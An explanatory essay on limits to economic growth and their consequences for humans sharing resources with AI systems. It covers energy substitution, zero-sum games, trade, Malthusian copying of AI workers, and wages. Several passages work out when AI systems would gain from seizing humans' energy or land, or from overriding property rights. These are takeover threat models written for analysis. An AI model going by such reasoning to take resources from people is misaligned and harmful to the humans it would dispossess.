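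But even with a huge number of untried recipes, the good ones may be hard to find, or not much better than today's. *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate. AI could supply that effort, but AI needs electricity to do research. If energy use were fixed and research effort grew only through more efficient chips, a million-fold improvement in efficiency would allow about 20 doublings, or about 260 years of growth at the present pace. Better software could extend that period, and faster growth would shorten it.

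### Whether energy would become absurdly cheap

Murphy argues that output cannot keep growing while energy and material use stays fixed, because the result would make no sense. If half the economy depends on physical resources when their use stops growing, and total output then rises tenfold each century, the physical half shrinks to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy, which nobody can live without, would be practically free. Murphy thinks this is ludicrous, because one person could then buy the whole supply and raise the price.

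In Do the Math's *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist*, Murphy recounts persuading an economist over dinner that energy could never fall below some minimum share of output, perhaps 1%. Once energy reached that minimum, Murphy argues, any attempt to grow would only raise the price of energy, which would be inflation and not real growth.

That last step is wrong. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson points to the Cobb-Douglas case, in which energy's share of income never changes and output can still grow without limit. In the table, energy's share stays at 10% while output rises 500-fold. The price of energy also rises 500-fold, but people have as much energy as before and far more of everything else. Growth does stop if substitution is poor, as Murphy expects, but energy then becomes very expensive, which is the opposite of the absurdity he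 describes.

Another reply, from the economist Noah Smith on the blog Noahpinion, is that air is finite and essential, yet it is free and nobody tries to corner the market in it. Anyone who tried would drive up the price with their own purchases and probably lose money. This answers Murphy's point about a single buyer, but air is a poor model for energy once its use can no longer grow. Air is free because there is far more of it than anyone can breathe, whereas an AI economy could presumably use every spare watt.

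Murphy later conceded that life could keep getting better with fixed energy use and that this would be a kind of growth, but he doubted that it could continue at 2% a year for thousands of years.

### Value per atom

Hanson also thinks growth must end, but for a different reason. In *Limits To Growth*, published on Overcoming Bias, he calculated that after 10,000 years of continued growth, each atom would have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times as well. Karnofsky adapted his calculation about atoms from this one.

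Hanson uses a gamble to show how extreme the second option is. He imagines someone living at subsistence whose satisfaction rises with the square root of their standard of living. A guaranteed rise to today's average, 20 times subsistence, would be worth √20, or about 4.5. A life 10^140 times better than subsistence would be worth 10^70. This person should therefore give up the guaranteed rise to roll 69 ten-sided dice and win the better life only if they all came up 1. The chance of winning is 1 in 10^69, which makes the gamble worth about 10. Hanson doubts that any experience could be that good for a human being.

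Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied on Econlib (2009) by imagining a universe with one person and a virtual reality machine that grants every wish. He asked why we shouldn't call that person's standard of living infinitely higher than ours. Hanson asks in response whether the person would give up a comfortable life for an arbitrarily small chance of using the machine. If nobody would take that gamble, infinity would be a poor measure of the income the machine provides.

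On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes one way around the limit, a new experience or drug that people value so highly that its market price is 10^85 dollars. He finds this conceivable but doesn't expect steady growth to lead there. Hanson accepts that someone could design creatures with such extreme preferences, so the argument, which is about human beings, may not hold for every AI. The argument concerns the next several thousand years and leaves room for a great deal of growth before output reaches the limit.

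### *The Limits to Growth* and its later tests

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report by MIT researchers for the Club of Rome, is the best-known forecast of an earlier end to growth. Its computer model, World3, linked population, food production, industry, pollution and non-renewable resources. Most runs ended in collapse before 2100, often around the middle of the century. This happened because pollution and depletion did their damage decades after the activity behind them, so the economy overshot what the planet could support. The model avoided decline only in runs that limited births and industrial output from 1975; doubling the resources, recycling more and controlling pollution were not enough.

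Critics attacked the book's assumptions. Three of them summed it up in a *New York Times* review as "Garbage In, Garbage Out". Researchers at the University of Sussex found that the results depended heavily on a few pessimistic assumptions. The economist Allen Kneese and a colleague told Congress that the model let population and pollution grow exponentially while technology improved only in occasional steps, if at all.

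Later comparisons with data have been more favorable to World3. Herrington (2021), in *Update to limits to growth*, recounts that in Turner's earlier checks the data most closely matched a scenario that ended in collapse. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2024), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's parameters to fit recent data and still got overshoot and collapse in the coming decade, though the peaks were higher and came a few years later than in the original. These results support the model less than they seem to, because a model can track decades of growth accurately and still be wrong about what ends it. New parameters also do not address objections to how World3 treats technology. The model tracks physical quantities and not money, so it does not test whether value could keep rising on a fixed supply of energy.

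### What has happened so far

The world economy has steadily used less energy per dollar of output, but it has never grown for long on a fixed energy supply. Murphy calculates that energy use per dollar falls by about 1.1% a year. Output has grown by about 3% a year and total energy use by about 2%. Some of the improvement in rich countries comes from moving factories abroad, and Murphy cites a study that found this in Switzerland. Material use has fallen less relative to output than energy use has. The world extracts more than three times as much raw material as in 1970, for an economy more than four times as large.

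If energy use stopped growing and output per unit of energy kept rising by 1.1% a year, output would also grow by 1.1% a year. Murphy expects slower growth, because most devices have less than a tenfold efficiency improvement left. A tenfold improvement would sustain 1% annual growth for 230 years, or 30% annual growth for less than nine.

### Bottlenecks to explosive growth

An input can hold back a fast-growing economy even while its supply grows, if it grows more slowly than everything else and is hard to replace. The Foundation for American Innovation's post quotes Charles Jones, who argues that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" and that the scarcer input takes a rising share of income. Jones has human labor in mind, but if AI could do all the work, the scarce input might be energy instead.

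If X grows by 30% a year and energy by 2% in the poor-substitutes formula, then after ten years X is almost 14 times its original size, but output is less than seven times its original size. Energy's share of income has risen from 10% to 56%, even though nothing in this example is near a physical ceiling.

One reason the post gives for doubting that 30% growth could last is that people must ultimately buy what the economy makes. This argument is weaker if AI systems buy things for their own purposes. Energy scarcity is a better reason for doubt, because substituting other things for energy takes time. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, people at first spent more of their income on energy, and only later bought smaller cars and insulated their homes. If the economy doubled every few years, people would have much less time to adjust.

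### What a scarce resource is worth to whoever takes it

Substitution also determines who gains from growth. Suppose AI systems own all of X and humans own all the energy. If X is a poor substitute for energy, the AI systems' income rises from 0.9 to about 2.5 as X grows to 9, and then falls. When X reaches 1,000, they earn less than 0.1 and the humans earn 9.8, so seizing a tenth of the energy would bring the AI systems about 11 times what they already earn. If X is a good substitute, the AI systems earn 813 at that point and the humans earn 2.9, so the same seizure would add less than 0.04% to the AI systems' income.

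In the Cobb-Douglas case, the energy is worth 50, more than in either of the other cases, but the AI systems already earn 451. A tenth of the energy would raise their income by about 1%, but they would risk their existing income to get it. Whether that risk would be worth taking depends on how much they would lose by fighting.

Income shares measure the value of a little more energy, which can differ greatly from the value of controlling all of it. In the Cobb-Douglas case, energy earns only 10% of income, but cutting it off would reduce output to zero. With good substitutes, and X at 100, losing all energy would reduce output by only about 2%. No real economy could run without energy, so the good-substitutes formula must be wrong when energy use is close to zero, and anyone able to cut off the whole supply would have more power than the price of energy suggests.

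Market prices could also mislead if an AI wanted energy for its own sake. An AI that cared only about running as many computations as possible would have no use for better medicines or songs, however much they added to the value of output. It might want the last power plant just as much even if energy fell to a tiny share of income.

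## Whether the end of growth makes every gain someone else's loss

An AI that wants energy for its own sake can get more of a fixed supply only if someone else gets less. In an online discussion of long-run growth, one writer extended this idea to everything people value. The writer argued that energy is the basis of all value and is conserved under the first law of thermodynamics, so the world as a whole must be zero-sum. The writer concluded that the conditions of the last few centuries, in which nearly everyone could gain together, would have to end.

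Someone replied that Earth is not a closed system. The Sun will keep supplying it with energy for billions of years, so people can keep doing useful work without breaking any physical law. The first writer then limited the claim to the reachable universe as a whole and conceded that this made it much less relevant except over extremely long periods.

The reply is right about Earth. The planet radiates about as much energy as it absorbs, but sunlight can do work that the outgoing heat mostly cannot. Still, the amount of sunlight each year is fixed, so the Sun alone does not explain how everyone can gain. The first writer is right that, under known physics, the reachable universe holds a finite supply of useful energy.

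A fixed amount of energy does not mean a fixed amount of welfare. Scientific American explains that under the first law of thermodynamics, energy in a closed system changes form while the total stays the same. When a house burns down, the total energy doesn't change, but the family that lived there is worse off and nobody else has to be better off. Conservation of energy has always held, so if it fixed total welfare, the improvements in health and income since 1800 would have required equal losses somewhere else in the universe.

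The argument works better for a creature that values only energy. In *Evolution as a zero sum game for energy*, Van Valen measures biological fitness by the energy available for expansion, whereas most biologists count offspring. By that measure, species that share a fixed energy supply can expand only by taking energy from one another. But this measures evolutionary success, and people care about many other things, as an AI might too.

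### What zero-sum means

Game theorists define "zero-sum" by how much the players like each outcome. If the numbers u₁ and u₂ represent this for two players, a game is zero-sum when u₁ + u₂ = 0 for every possible outcome.

The zero has no special meaning, because the scales are arbitrary, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer*, an essay on game theory, shows that multiplying one player's numbers by 100 leaves the game unchanged, even though the two players' numbers may no longer add up to a constant. What matters is that the players rank all outcomes in exactly opposite orders. For any two outcomes a and b,

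u₁(a) ≥ u₁(b) exactly when u₂(a) ≤ u₂(b).

*Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, 2024) proves that if two players rank all outcomes, and all gambles over those outcomes, in opposite order, their game becomes zero-sum after rescaling. Finding two outcomes, or two gambles, that both sides rank the same way is therefore enough to show that a situation is not zero-sum.

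Two sides dividing a fixed resource often both prefer one outcome to another. Suppose they share 100 units, and each values its holding at the square root of its size, because each extra unit matters less than the one before. An even split is worth √50, or about 7.1, to each side, while a coin toss for all 100 units is worth 5 on average. Both sides therefore prefer the even split, even though neither can get more units without the other getting fewer. War is also a gamble, so this preference gives them a reason to avoid it.

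In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom consider a more lopsided split between humans and AI systems that could get far more well-being from the same resources. The digital minds would get 99.99% of everything and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants as much total well-being as possible, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. By ordinary human standards, they think, it may be more than 90% as good as humans having everything. A coin toss for everything would be worth only about half as much to either side as getting everything for certain. Their estimate for humans assumes wealth many orders of magnitude greater than today's, so it could still hold after growth had stopped if the limit to wealth were high enough.

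A truly zero-sum relationship would be much stranger than ordinary rivalry. If a fire destroyed a human town, the AI would be better off just because people were worse off, even if it got nothing from the fire. An AI that wanted to outrank humans might count that as a gain, but one that only wanted energy would not.

### Gains from exchange when nothing grows

In a simple example, humans and an AI evenly split 50 units of Earth's surface and 50 units of energy in space, so each owns 25 units of both. Humans value a unit of surface at 3 and a unit of energy in space at 1, because they need somewhere to live. The AI values a unit of energy in space at 3 and a unit of surface at 1, because its machines run well in orbit. Each side therefore values its own property at 25 × 3 + 25 × 1 = 100.

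If humans trade all their energy in space for all of the AI's land, each side's property becomes worth 50 × 3 = 150. Both are 50% better off, even though there are still only 100 units.

Humans and the AI could both gain from trade even if both preferred Earth. Suppose the AI values each unit of Earth's surface at 3 and each unit of energy in space at 2, perhaps because its factories are already on the ground. Humans could offer it two units of energy in space for one of surface. They would give up energy worth 2 to them for surface worth 3, while the AI would give up surface worth 3 to it for energy worth 4. If humans traded all 25 of their units in space at that rate, each side would gain 12.5.

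The trade works because a unit of surface is worth three units of energy in space to humans and only one and a half to the AI. Any exchange rate between those two benefits both sides. If the AI valued surface more highly relative to energy in space than humans did, people would instead give the AI surface in exchange for energy. If the two sides valued the resources in the same proportions, they would gain nothing by swapping them.

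In this example, each side always wants more and values its last unit as much as its first. So even an AI that could always use more resources to further its goal can gain from trade.

Australian farmers have made gains like these with a limited supply of water. In the southern Murray-Darling Basin, regulators cap how much water farms can take from the rivers, and farms can trade their allowances. Rafey (2023), in *Droughts, Deluges, and (River) Diversions*, estimated how each farm's output depends on water, then compared output under the allocations before and after trading. Between 2007 and 2015, trading raised output by 4% to 6%, as much as avoiding an 8% to 12% cut in every farm's water.

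Water trading helped farmers most when water was scarcest. In a 2020 version of *Droughts, deluges, and (river) diversions*, Rafey estimates the gain at 8% to 12% of output for farms and regions that were short of water, but often close to zero where water was plentiful. A tighter limit therefore left farmers with more to gain from trading with each other. However, these farmers had well-defined water rights under a single government. Rafey also notes that other researchers found limited or even negative gains from water trading in California, Chile and Spain, partly because of high transaction costs and local protectionism.

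Even when there is only one resource, and so nothing to swap, two parties can still gain by sharing effort. If both want to know whether an asteroid will hit Earth, one can do the calculation and tell the other. They can also pool resources for things they both value. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a case in which each party values simulations of itself a thousand times as much as a good that everyone values. If enough of them agree to fund the shared good, each gets a million times as much of it as it could produce alone, and is a thousand times better off by its own standards than if it had spent its resources on simulations.

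That result holds only with a very large number of parties. Two equally rich parties would get only twice as much of the shared good as either could buy alone, so the agreement would benefit them only if both valued that good more than half as much as what they wanted for themselves. An AI whose goals had little in common with human ones would have no reason to agree.

Eventually the parties could run out of such gains. *Is the far future inevitably zero sum*, an online post, discusses the claim that once everyone has extracted all possible value from the physical world, only its distribution will be left to compete over. War could still harm both sides then, even though no peaceful change could benefit both. Suppose there are 100 units of value and fighting would destroy 20, leaving 80 to divide. As long as both sides agree on who would probably win, some way of dividing the full 100 gives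 each more than it could expect from fighting. The set of such divisions, called the bargaining range, is narrow if the AI could win with almost no damage.

### How much of its share a party can lose

The premise does contain some truth, because growth lets one party lose part of its share without ending up with less. If the total is T and a party's share is s, the party has sT. After the total grows at rate g and the share changes to s′, the party has s′T(1 + g). It has at least as much as before if s′ is no smaller than s/(1 + g), so the largest fraction of its share that it can afford to lose is

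1 − 1/(1 + g) = g/(1 + g).

| Change in the total | Fraction of its share a party can lose | Smallest safe share for a party that had half |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0 | 50% |
| 2% growth | 1.96% | 49.0% |
| 30% growth | 23.1% | 38.5% |
| 50% growth | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Thousandfold increase | 99.9% | 0.05% |

If an economy grows by 2% a year for 35 years, a party's share of it can halve without an absolute loss. If the economy instead shrinks by 2%, two parties that each had half would both need about 51% to keep what they had, which is impossible. The end of growth therefore makes redistribution harder to accept. Stagnation can also convince people that every gain is someone else's loss, and they may act on that belief even when they could still gain from trade.

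*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* compares the last two rows of the table to argue that the prospect of enormous growth would reduce the incentive to fight. A party that starts with 0.5 out of a total of 1 is left with 0.15, less than a third of what it had, if the total grows by 50% and its rival takes 90%. If the total grows a thousandfold and the rival takes the same share, the party has 100, which is 200 times what it had.

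The rival may still be tempted to take the larger share. Economists often assume that the value of wealth rises with its logarithm. On that assumption, holding 90% instead of half is worth an extra ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.59, whether the total is 1.5 or 1,000. The essay's argument needs a further assumption, stated in a footnote, that people care less about doubling a huge windfall than about doubling what they have now. That seems true of most people, but it might not be true of an AI.

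A growing total doesn't guarantee that everyone gains, either. The 2026 essay *Positive sum doesn't mean "win-win"* gives the example of one person gaining $5 while another loses $2. The winner could compensate the loser and still come out ahead, but only if the winnings are transferable, everyone knows how much each gained or lost, and the winner can commit in advance to paying. If AI made the world much richer but priced people out of their homes, they would depend on someone keeping a promise to compensate them after they had moved out.

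### What stays contested however fast the economy grows

The formula applies to each good separately, and some goods never become more plentiful. The economist Fred Hirsch wrote about positional goods, which people value for how they compare with what others have. Status is the clearest example, because there is still only one richest person even if everyone becomes ten times richer.

Growth also cannot increase the supply of unique land, since builders can put up more apartments but not a second Jerusalem. If two rivals for the same site both become ten times richer, each can bid ten times as much, but one of them still goes without it.

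Unequal growth can make such contests more one-sided. Say an AI and a human community start equally rich, and the AI's wealth grows 30% a year while the community's grows 2%. After ten years, the people are 22% richer, but the AI is 11 times as rich as they are. It can outbid them for any site both want, even though growth has made them better off in other ways.

Political control is probably the most important of these goods, because whoever makes the laws can decide who keeps everything else. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital minds became a large majority, democratic principles would entitle them to political control, including control over property rights and the transfer payments that people might live on. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* predicts that great abundance would ease competition for status to some degree, but acknowledges that the desire for power over others would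 remain a problem.

Even a contest for power is not fully zero-sum. A commenter on *"Zero Sum" is a misnomer* suggests the more careful phrase "zero sum in political power", since a legislature has a fixed number of seats but can govern well or badly. Humans and AI systems could also divide authority, with people deciding how to use Earth's surface and AI systems making the rules in orbit. Both might prefer this to fighting over who rules everywhere. But it would be safe for people only while the AI systems could not overrule them.

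## What happens when AI workers multiply up to the limit

A fixed supply that two groups can easily share gets harder to share if one group keeps growing. Thomas Malthus made this argument about people in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). Several economists have since applied it to AI workers, which could multiply much faster than people.

### Malthus's mechanism

Malthus thought population could grow exponentially but the food supply could not. When wages are high, more children survive, and more workers share the same land. Each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so wages fall. They stop falling when workers earn just enough to stay alive and replace themselves. Below that level, hunger and disease would shrink the population until wages recovered. Economists call this stable state a Malthusian equilibrium. A better plow raises wages only for a while,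 because the population grows until wages fall back to their old level.

Forecasts based on this reasoning have done badly, as Naudé (2023) recounts in *Melancholy Hues*. In 1960, a paper in *Science* extrapolated world population growth and predicted that the population would approach infinity on Friday, November 13, 2026. The actual population is a little over eight billion. In 1968, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s, but the rate of death from famine has fallen by about 99% since the 1960s. Synthetic fertilizer was a large part of the reason, and by 2008 it was feeding nearly half the world. People also had fewer children as they got richer, so the population never outgrew the food supply.

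Growth in the number of AI workers might not slow down in the same way. It takes about 20 years to raise and train a person, but a company can copy an AI worker as soon as it has a computer to run the copy on. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom point out that people can keep building hardware as long as its output pays for it, so population changes that would take humans centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime. This could happen even if the AI systems don't want descendants, because their owners profit from another copy whenever it earns more than it costs to run.

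### A model of copying

Suppose that N workers use a fixed amount R of some resource, such as land or energy, and that their output is

Y = A × R^b × N^(1−b).

A is the level of technology, and b, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how much output depends on the resource. Humans and AI systems do the same work equally well, so N counts both. Under competition, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output:

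w = (1 − b) × A × (R/N)^b.

Let c be the cost of keeping one AI copy running, including its hardware. Copying pays as long as w is above c, so it continues until the two are equal. Setting w = c and solving for N gives

N = R × [(1 − b)A/c]^(1/b).

Doubling R doubles the number of copies but leaves the final wage at c. Workers share a fraction 1 − b of output, and the owners of the resource collect the remaining fraction b.

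For example, suppose it takes 10 units to sustain a person and 1 unit to sustain an AI worker, with b = 0.5, A = 20 and R = 100.

| Situation | Workers | Wage | Income of resource owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people, no AI | 25 | 20 | 500 |
| People multiply until they earn only their upkeep | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| AI workers multiply until they earn only their upkeep | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| The same, with twice the resource | 20,000 | 1 | 20,000 |
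| The same, with twice the technology level instead | 40,000 | 1 | 40,000 |

The 25 people start out earning twice what they need to live. Copying AI workers then multiplies output by 20 and cuts the wage to a tenth of what a person needs. If an AI worker can do the work of several people, the formula still holds, with c as the cost of one person's worth of work.

Land and energy earn far less than half of output today, and with a smaller b, the wage falls much less as workers multiply. Halving the wage takes 2^(1/b) times as many workers, which is four times as many when b is 0.5 but about a thousand times as many when b is 0.1.

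The model also measures upkeep in goods of all kinds. But if copies mainly need electricity, copying stops when a day's wage buys just enough to run one copy for a day. Better technology could let that wage buy more and more songs or medicines, yet a person who needs ten times as much energy as a copy still could not live on it.

### The race between growth and copying

Each year the wage in this model changes by a factor of

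(1 + g_A) × [(1 + g_R)/(1 + g_N)]^b,

where g_A, g_R and g_N are the growth rates of technology, the resource and the number of workers. If b is 0.5, and technology and the resource both grow by 2% a year, wages rise as long as the workforce grows by less than about 6% a year. The world's human population has never grown nearly that fast.

If AI copying made the workforce grow by 30% a year instead, wages would fall by almost 10% a year. Someone earning ten times human subsistence would fall to subsistence in about 23 years. Preventing the fall in wages would take technological progress of about 13% a year, or only 2.5% if b were 0.1. AI researchers might well progress that fast for a time, since the copies that compete with people for work can also invent things.

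*AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett, 2025) uses a similar model with capital added, and describes two regimes. In the first, a growing population of AI workers produces enough innovation to keep wages up. In the second, technology approaches its physical limits, and further copying of AI workers pushes wages down. Barnett guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The model doesn't produce these probabilities.

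Wages could also fall well before growth reaches any ultimate limit. Barnett points out that the world's computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the American rail network would be a huge job. If AI workers multiply faster than the factories and railways they need, this infrastructure acts like a fixed resource until construction catches up.

### What other economists expect wages to do

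Wages can even fall during a boom. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (Hanson, 2001) added intelligent machines to a standard growth model, using numbers Hanson considered conservative. In the model, world output grew by 45% a year, compared with 4.3% without the machines. But wages fell about as fast as computer prices, which he assumed would halve every two years, because employers would not pay a person more than the cost of a machine that did the same job. Whether wages fall depends on how fast the economy grows compared with how fast people can make cheap substitutes for workers.

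Hanson allows for an exception in which human wages rise with the economy because customers keep spending a fixed share of their money on services that only humans can provide. They might do so because being served by a real person carries status. In his example, output then doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. He separately extrapolated from history that such rapid growth would start around 2025, but the world economy still grows by only a few percent a year.

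*Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) describes a "Malthusian race" between humans and AI systems that nobody owns. Both need scarce resources to survive and reproduce, but computing gets cheaper every year, while feeding and housing a person takes about as many resources as it always did. At first there is little competition, because AI systems mostly need things like silicon that people have little use for, and humans as a whole benefit from trading with them. Later, the growing number of AI systems drives up the price of land and energy. The human population might then shrink without anyone starving, because too few people feel they can afford the space and education they want for their children.

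Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a milder conclusion. In his model, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on, and a person's wage settles at or somewhat below the value of the computing needed to replace them. Wages stop rising with the economy, so labor's share of income shrinks toward zero. But total wages don't fall below their level before AI. Restrepo argues this by imagining that a representative group of workers moves to a zone without AI. If they could produce more there than they earned outside, the move would raise total output, and a competitive market would already have made that gain.

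The argument works only if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs. People in a zone without AI would also need land and energy, and would have to compete with the AI economy for both. Restrepo acknowledges this, but adds that combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise. The example in the table fits that claim. If the 25 people own the resource, their total wages fall from 500 to 25, but their combined income from wages and the resource rises from 1,000 to 10,025.

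Restrepo also cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second in 2023, and that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^16 to 10^18, though estimates for the brain are very rough. On these figures, matching eight billion brains would take 16 to 23 doublings of the 2023 total, or about two decades at one doubling a year.

The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model automation that takes over tasks in order of difficulty. As Noah Smith summarizes their results, people with skills that machines lack can earn a large premium until machines master the last task, and then human wages suddenly collapse, though not to zero. Scarce land and energy can push wages down further, while innovation can push them up. In a survey of such models, Trammell and Korinek also find that wages could rise or fall, depending on returns to scale, the importance of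 natural resources and the kind of technology people develop.

### Comparative advantage and its exception

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, Noah Smith (2024) is more optimistic about wages than most of these writers. He argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything, because of comparative advantage. A person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less by doing it than AI would.

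In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value by doing a doctor's work for an hour, or $2,000 by doing an engineer's. A human doctor produces $200 an hour. Using the computing power for medicine would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering for $1,000 of medicine, so the human sees the patient despite producing a fifth as much value.

This is a good argument that people will have something useful to do, but it doesn't establish what the work will pay. If five appointments with the human are worth one with the AI, nobody will pay the human more than a fifth of what the computing costs. If the computing costs $2,000, that cap is $400 and the human is worth hiring, but if it costs $50, the cap is only $10. Barnett likewise objects that comparative advantage is compatible with wages too low to buy food. Restrepo adds that when one trading partner is far larger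 than the other, the larger one may produce both goods itself, and its costs then set both prices.

Smith replies that computing will never become cheap in this sense, however much of it there is, because a richer society will always find more valuable uses for it. That is true if something keeps people from building more computers. Otherwise they will keep building until another computer earns only what it costs to make and run, as in the copying model. So the disagreement is about what limits the supply of computing, and whether people need that same thing to live.

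Smith acknowledges that comparative advantage protects people when the limit applies only to AI, such as a shortage of chip factories, but not when the limit is energy. People need energy too, and energy owners might earn more by running computers than by growing food. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but once cars arrived, city land and human labor became too valuable to use for keeping horses. Smith also mentions India in the late 1800s, where growing crops for distant buyers is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

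A rough calculation suggests land could face the same pressure. The world has about 2,000 square meters of cropland per person. Solar panels covering that area would supply about 70 kilowatts on average, enough to run dozens of today's AI chips. If those chips earned more than the harvest was worth, a landowner interested only in profit would stop farming.

Smith doubts that energy will be the only limit. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, which suggests that other bottlenecks matter more, and people don't need chip factories to survive. This argument fits the present reasonably well, but if AI systems come to design and build the factories, those bottlenecks might disappear, leaving energy and land as the limits. When Smith republished the essay in 2026, he stressed this danger and called for laws to stop AI from using too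 much energy or land. But in *Banning data centers would blow up the U.S. economy*, also from 2026, he warns that banning data centers now would do serious economic harm.

### Living on property instead of wages

Low wages are a disaster only for people who have no other income. Hanson notes that human incomes could rise rapidly while wages collapse, if humans kept a constant share of capital. The economist Bryan Caplan, restating Hanson's view in *What the Future Holds*, describes a world where humans live well above subsistence and a vastly larger number of machines earn only enough to cover their upkeep. In Nick Bostrom's bleaker version, quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, most people might be idle and very poor, living on savings or state subsidies, though with access to extremely advanced technology.

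Which of these is right depends on how much people own. If the 25 people in the example own equal shares of the resource, each person's income rises from 40 to 401. If five of them own all of it, each owner receives 2,001 and the other twenty get 1 each, but they need 10 each. A tax of 1.8% on the owners' resource income would cover the shortfall.

In practice the tax would have to be higher, because copying also makes the resource more expensive. In the example, its price rises from 5 to 100 per unit. Suppose each person needs half a unit to live on. The cost of that half unit rises from 2.5 to 50, while their other spending stays at 7.5, so a person without property now needs 57.5 instead of 10. Supporting twenty such people would take about 11% of the owners' income. The owners could afford this, but someone has to be willing and able to collect the tax, and if AI systems owned the resource,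 people would have to get the money from them.

People who own the land they live on don't have this problem, as long as they keep it. Korinek and Stiglitz worry that owners would sell, because humans may be less patient than AI systems, and because AI systems could earn more from the land and so offer more for it. They suggest limiting such sales, which would create a kind of human "reservation", and giving people permanent rights to a flow of energy. Another option is an income that rises with the price of what people need. This would help people who own property now, but not those who start with none, unless governments gave them a share first.

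### Regulating the number of copies

A basic income can fail if AI workers are entitled to it too. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rapid copying could exhaust the money and push an equal payment below what a human needs. Suppose the government in the example taxes away all resource income and divides it equally among humans and copies. The payment makes each copy more profitable, so copying continues until the wage and the payment together equal 1. The workforce grows from 10,000 to 40,000, and every human and copy receives a wage of 0.5 and a payment of 0.5.

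Avoiding this means either giving humans special treatment or limiting copying. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if people could produce a baby every few minutes, societies would probably restrict reproduction, and that similar rules for digital minds might be fair. A government could require anyone who makes a copy to post a bond for its upkeep, or issue a fixed number of copying permits.

In the model, limiting copying to keep the workforce at 100 would hold the wage at 10, just enough for a person to live on, but output would be 2,000 instead of 20,000. An illegal copy would earn 10 and cost 1, so smuggling would be very profitable. Hanson makes a similar point about minimum wages for emulated human minds (computer simulations of particular people's brains). According to Gizmodo, he expects such laws to put a country at a disadvantage against its competitors and to encourage hidden copies,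 so enforcement might have to be draconian. Taxing the owners would reduce output far less than capping the workforce, but the tax would have to reach owners who could move their computers elsewhere.

### How well Malthus fits the past

Some historians doubt that the Malthusian model describes even the preindustrial world well. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)*, an essay by a historian of Rome, accepts that Malthus's conclusion follows from his premises but argues that the premises were usually wrong. World population has grown more or less continuously since farming began, which would be surprising if it had reached a limit. New crops, tools, trade routes and institutions kept making room for growth, and premodern populations grew so slowly that the benefits could last for centuries.

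Living standards could also rise when grain per person did not. If fewer people were needed to grow food, others could make pottery or build aqueducts, which ordinary people sometimes got to use. The essay still finds Malthusian effects in particular places, such as medieval Europe, where wages were under pressure before the Black Death and often rose after it. Even there, scarcity was at most a small part of why the plague killed so many.

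These are good reasons to distrust Malthus on human history, but the most important of them may not apply to AI. A population that grows by 0.1% a year takes about 700 years to double, which leaves plenty of time for farming to improve. At 30% a year, it doubles in under three years. AI systems also have no obvious equivalent of the fall in birth rates that came with prosperity. Even if most owners chose not to make more copies, the workforce would keep growing as long as some did. Technology could still keep ahead of this growth, but it would have to improve much faster than it did in the past, and it could do so only until it reached its own limits.

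### From low wages to conflict

If AI workers can completely replace people and their owners keep copying them, the model predicts that people who live by working and own nothing will lose access to land and energy because they can't pay for it. This could happen without anyone attacking them. A higher resource limit would delay it but not prevent it. People with enough property would get richer, at least for as long as they kept it.

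Conflict also requires someone to stop respecting property. Korinek and Stiglitz mention in a footnote that their proposals assume AI systems would not use their power to override property rights. Hanson, who expects machine wages to fall to subsistence, writes in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* that he finds it inexplicable that people expect digital minds to exterminate humans soon. He is right that low wages don't imply extermination, but the process that impoverishes workers also makes land and energy much more valuable, which raises the reward for seizing them. Humans without property might be the first to try, since they would have the least to lose.

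## Whether an AI with plenty would leave humans their share

AI might also make an economy so productive that nobody has much reason to take anything from anyone. In this state, called post-scarcity, the goods people need would cost almost nothing, but land, status and political power could still be scarce.

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes imagined people being eight times better off a century later. He divided human needs into two classes. People feel absolute needs, such as the need for food, whatever their neighbors have, and Keynes thought the economy might satisfy these fairly soon. Relative needs are those people feel only because meeting them would make them superior to others. He thought these might have no limit, because they rise with the general standard of living.

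Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now makes a similar promise about AI, predicting "an era of radical abundance" if everything goes well (Fortune, 2025). That condition presumably includes AI systems doing what people want, so we can't infer from his prediction how a rich AI with other goals would treat people.

If the economy grows large enough, supporting humans will almost certainly take only a small share of its output. It doesn't follow that an AI would have a reason to support them, since it could have the resources to do so without wanting to.

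### The price of Earth's sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long warned that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. His 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little* answers AI enthusiasts who say the solar system is so large that superintelligences will leave Earth alone.

The argument starts with how little sunlight Earth receives. At Earth's distance d, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πr², where r is its radius, so it intercepts a fraction

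πr² / 4πd² = r² / 4d².

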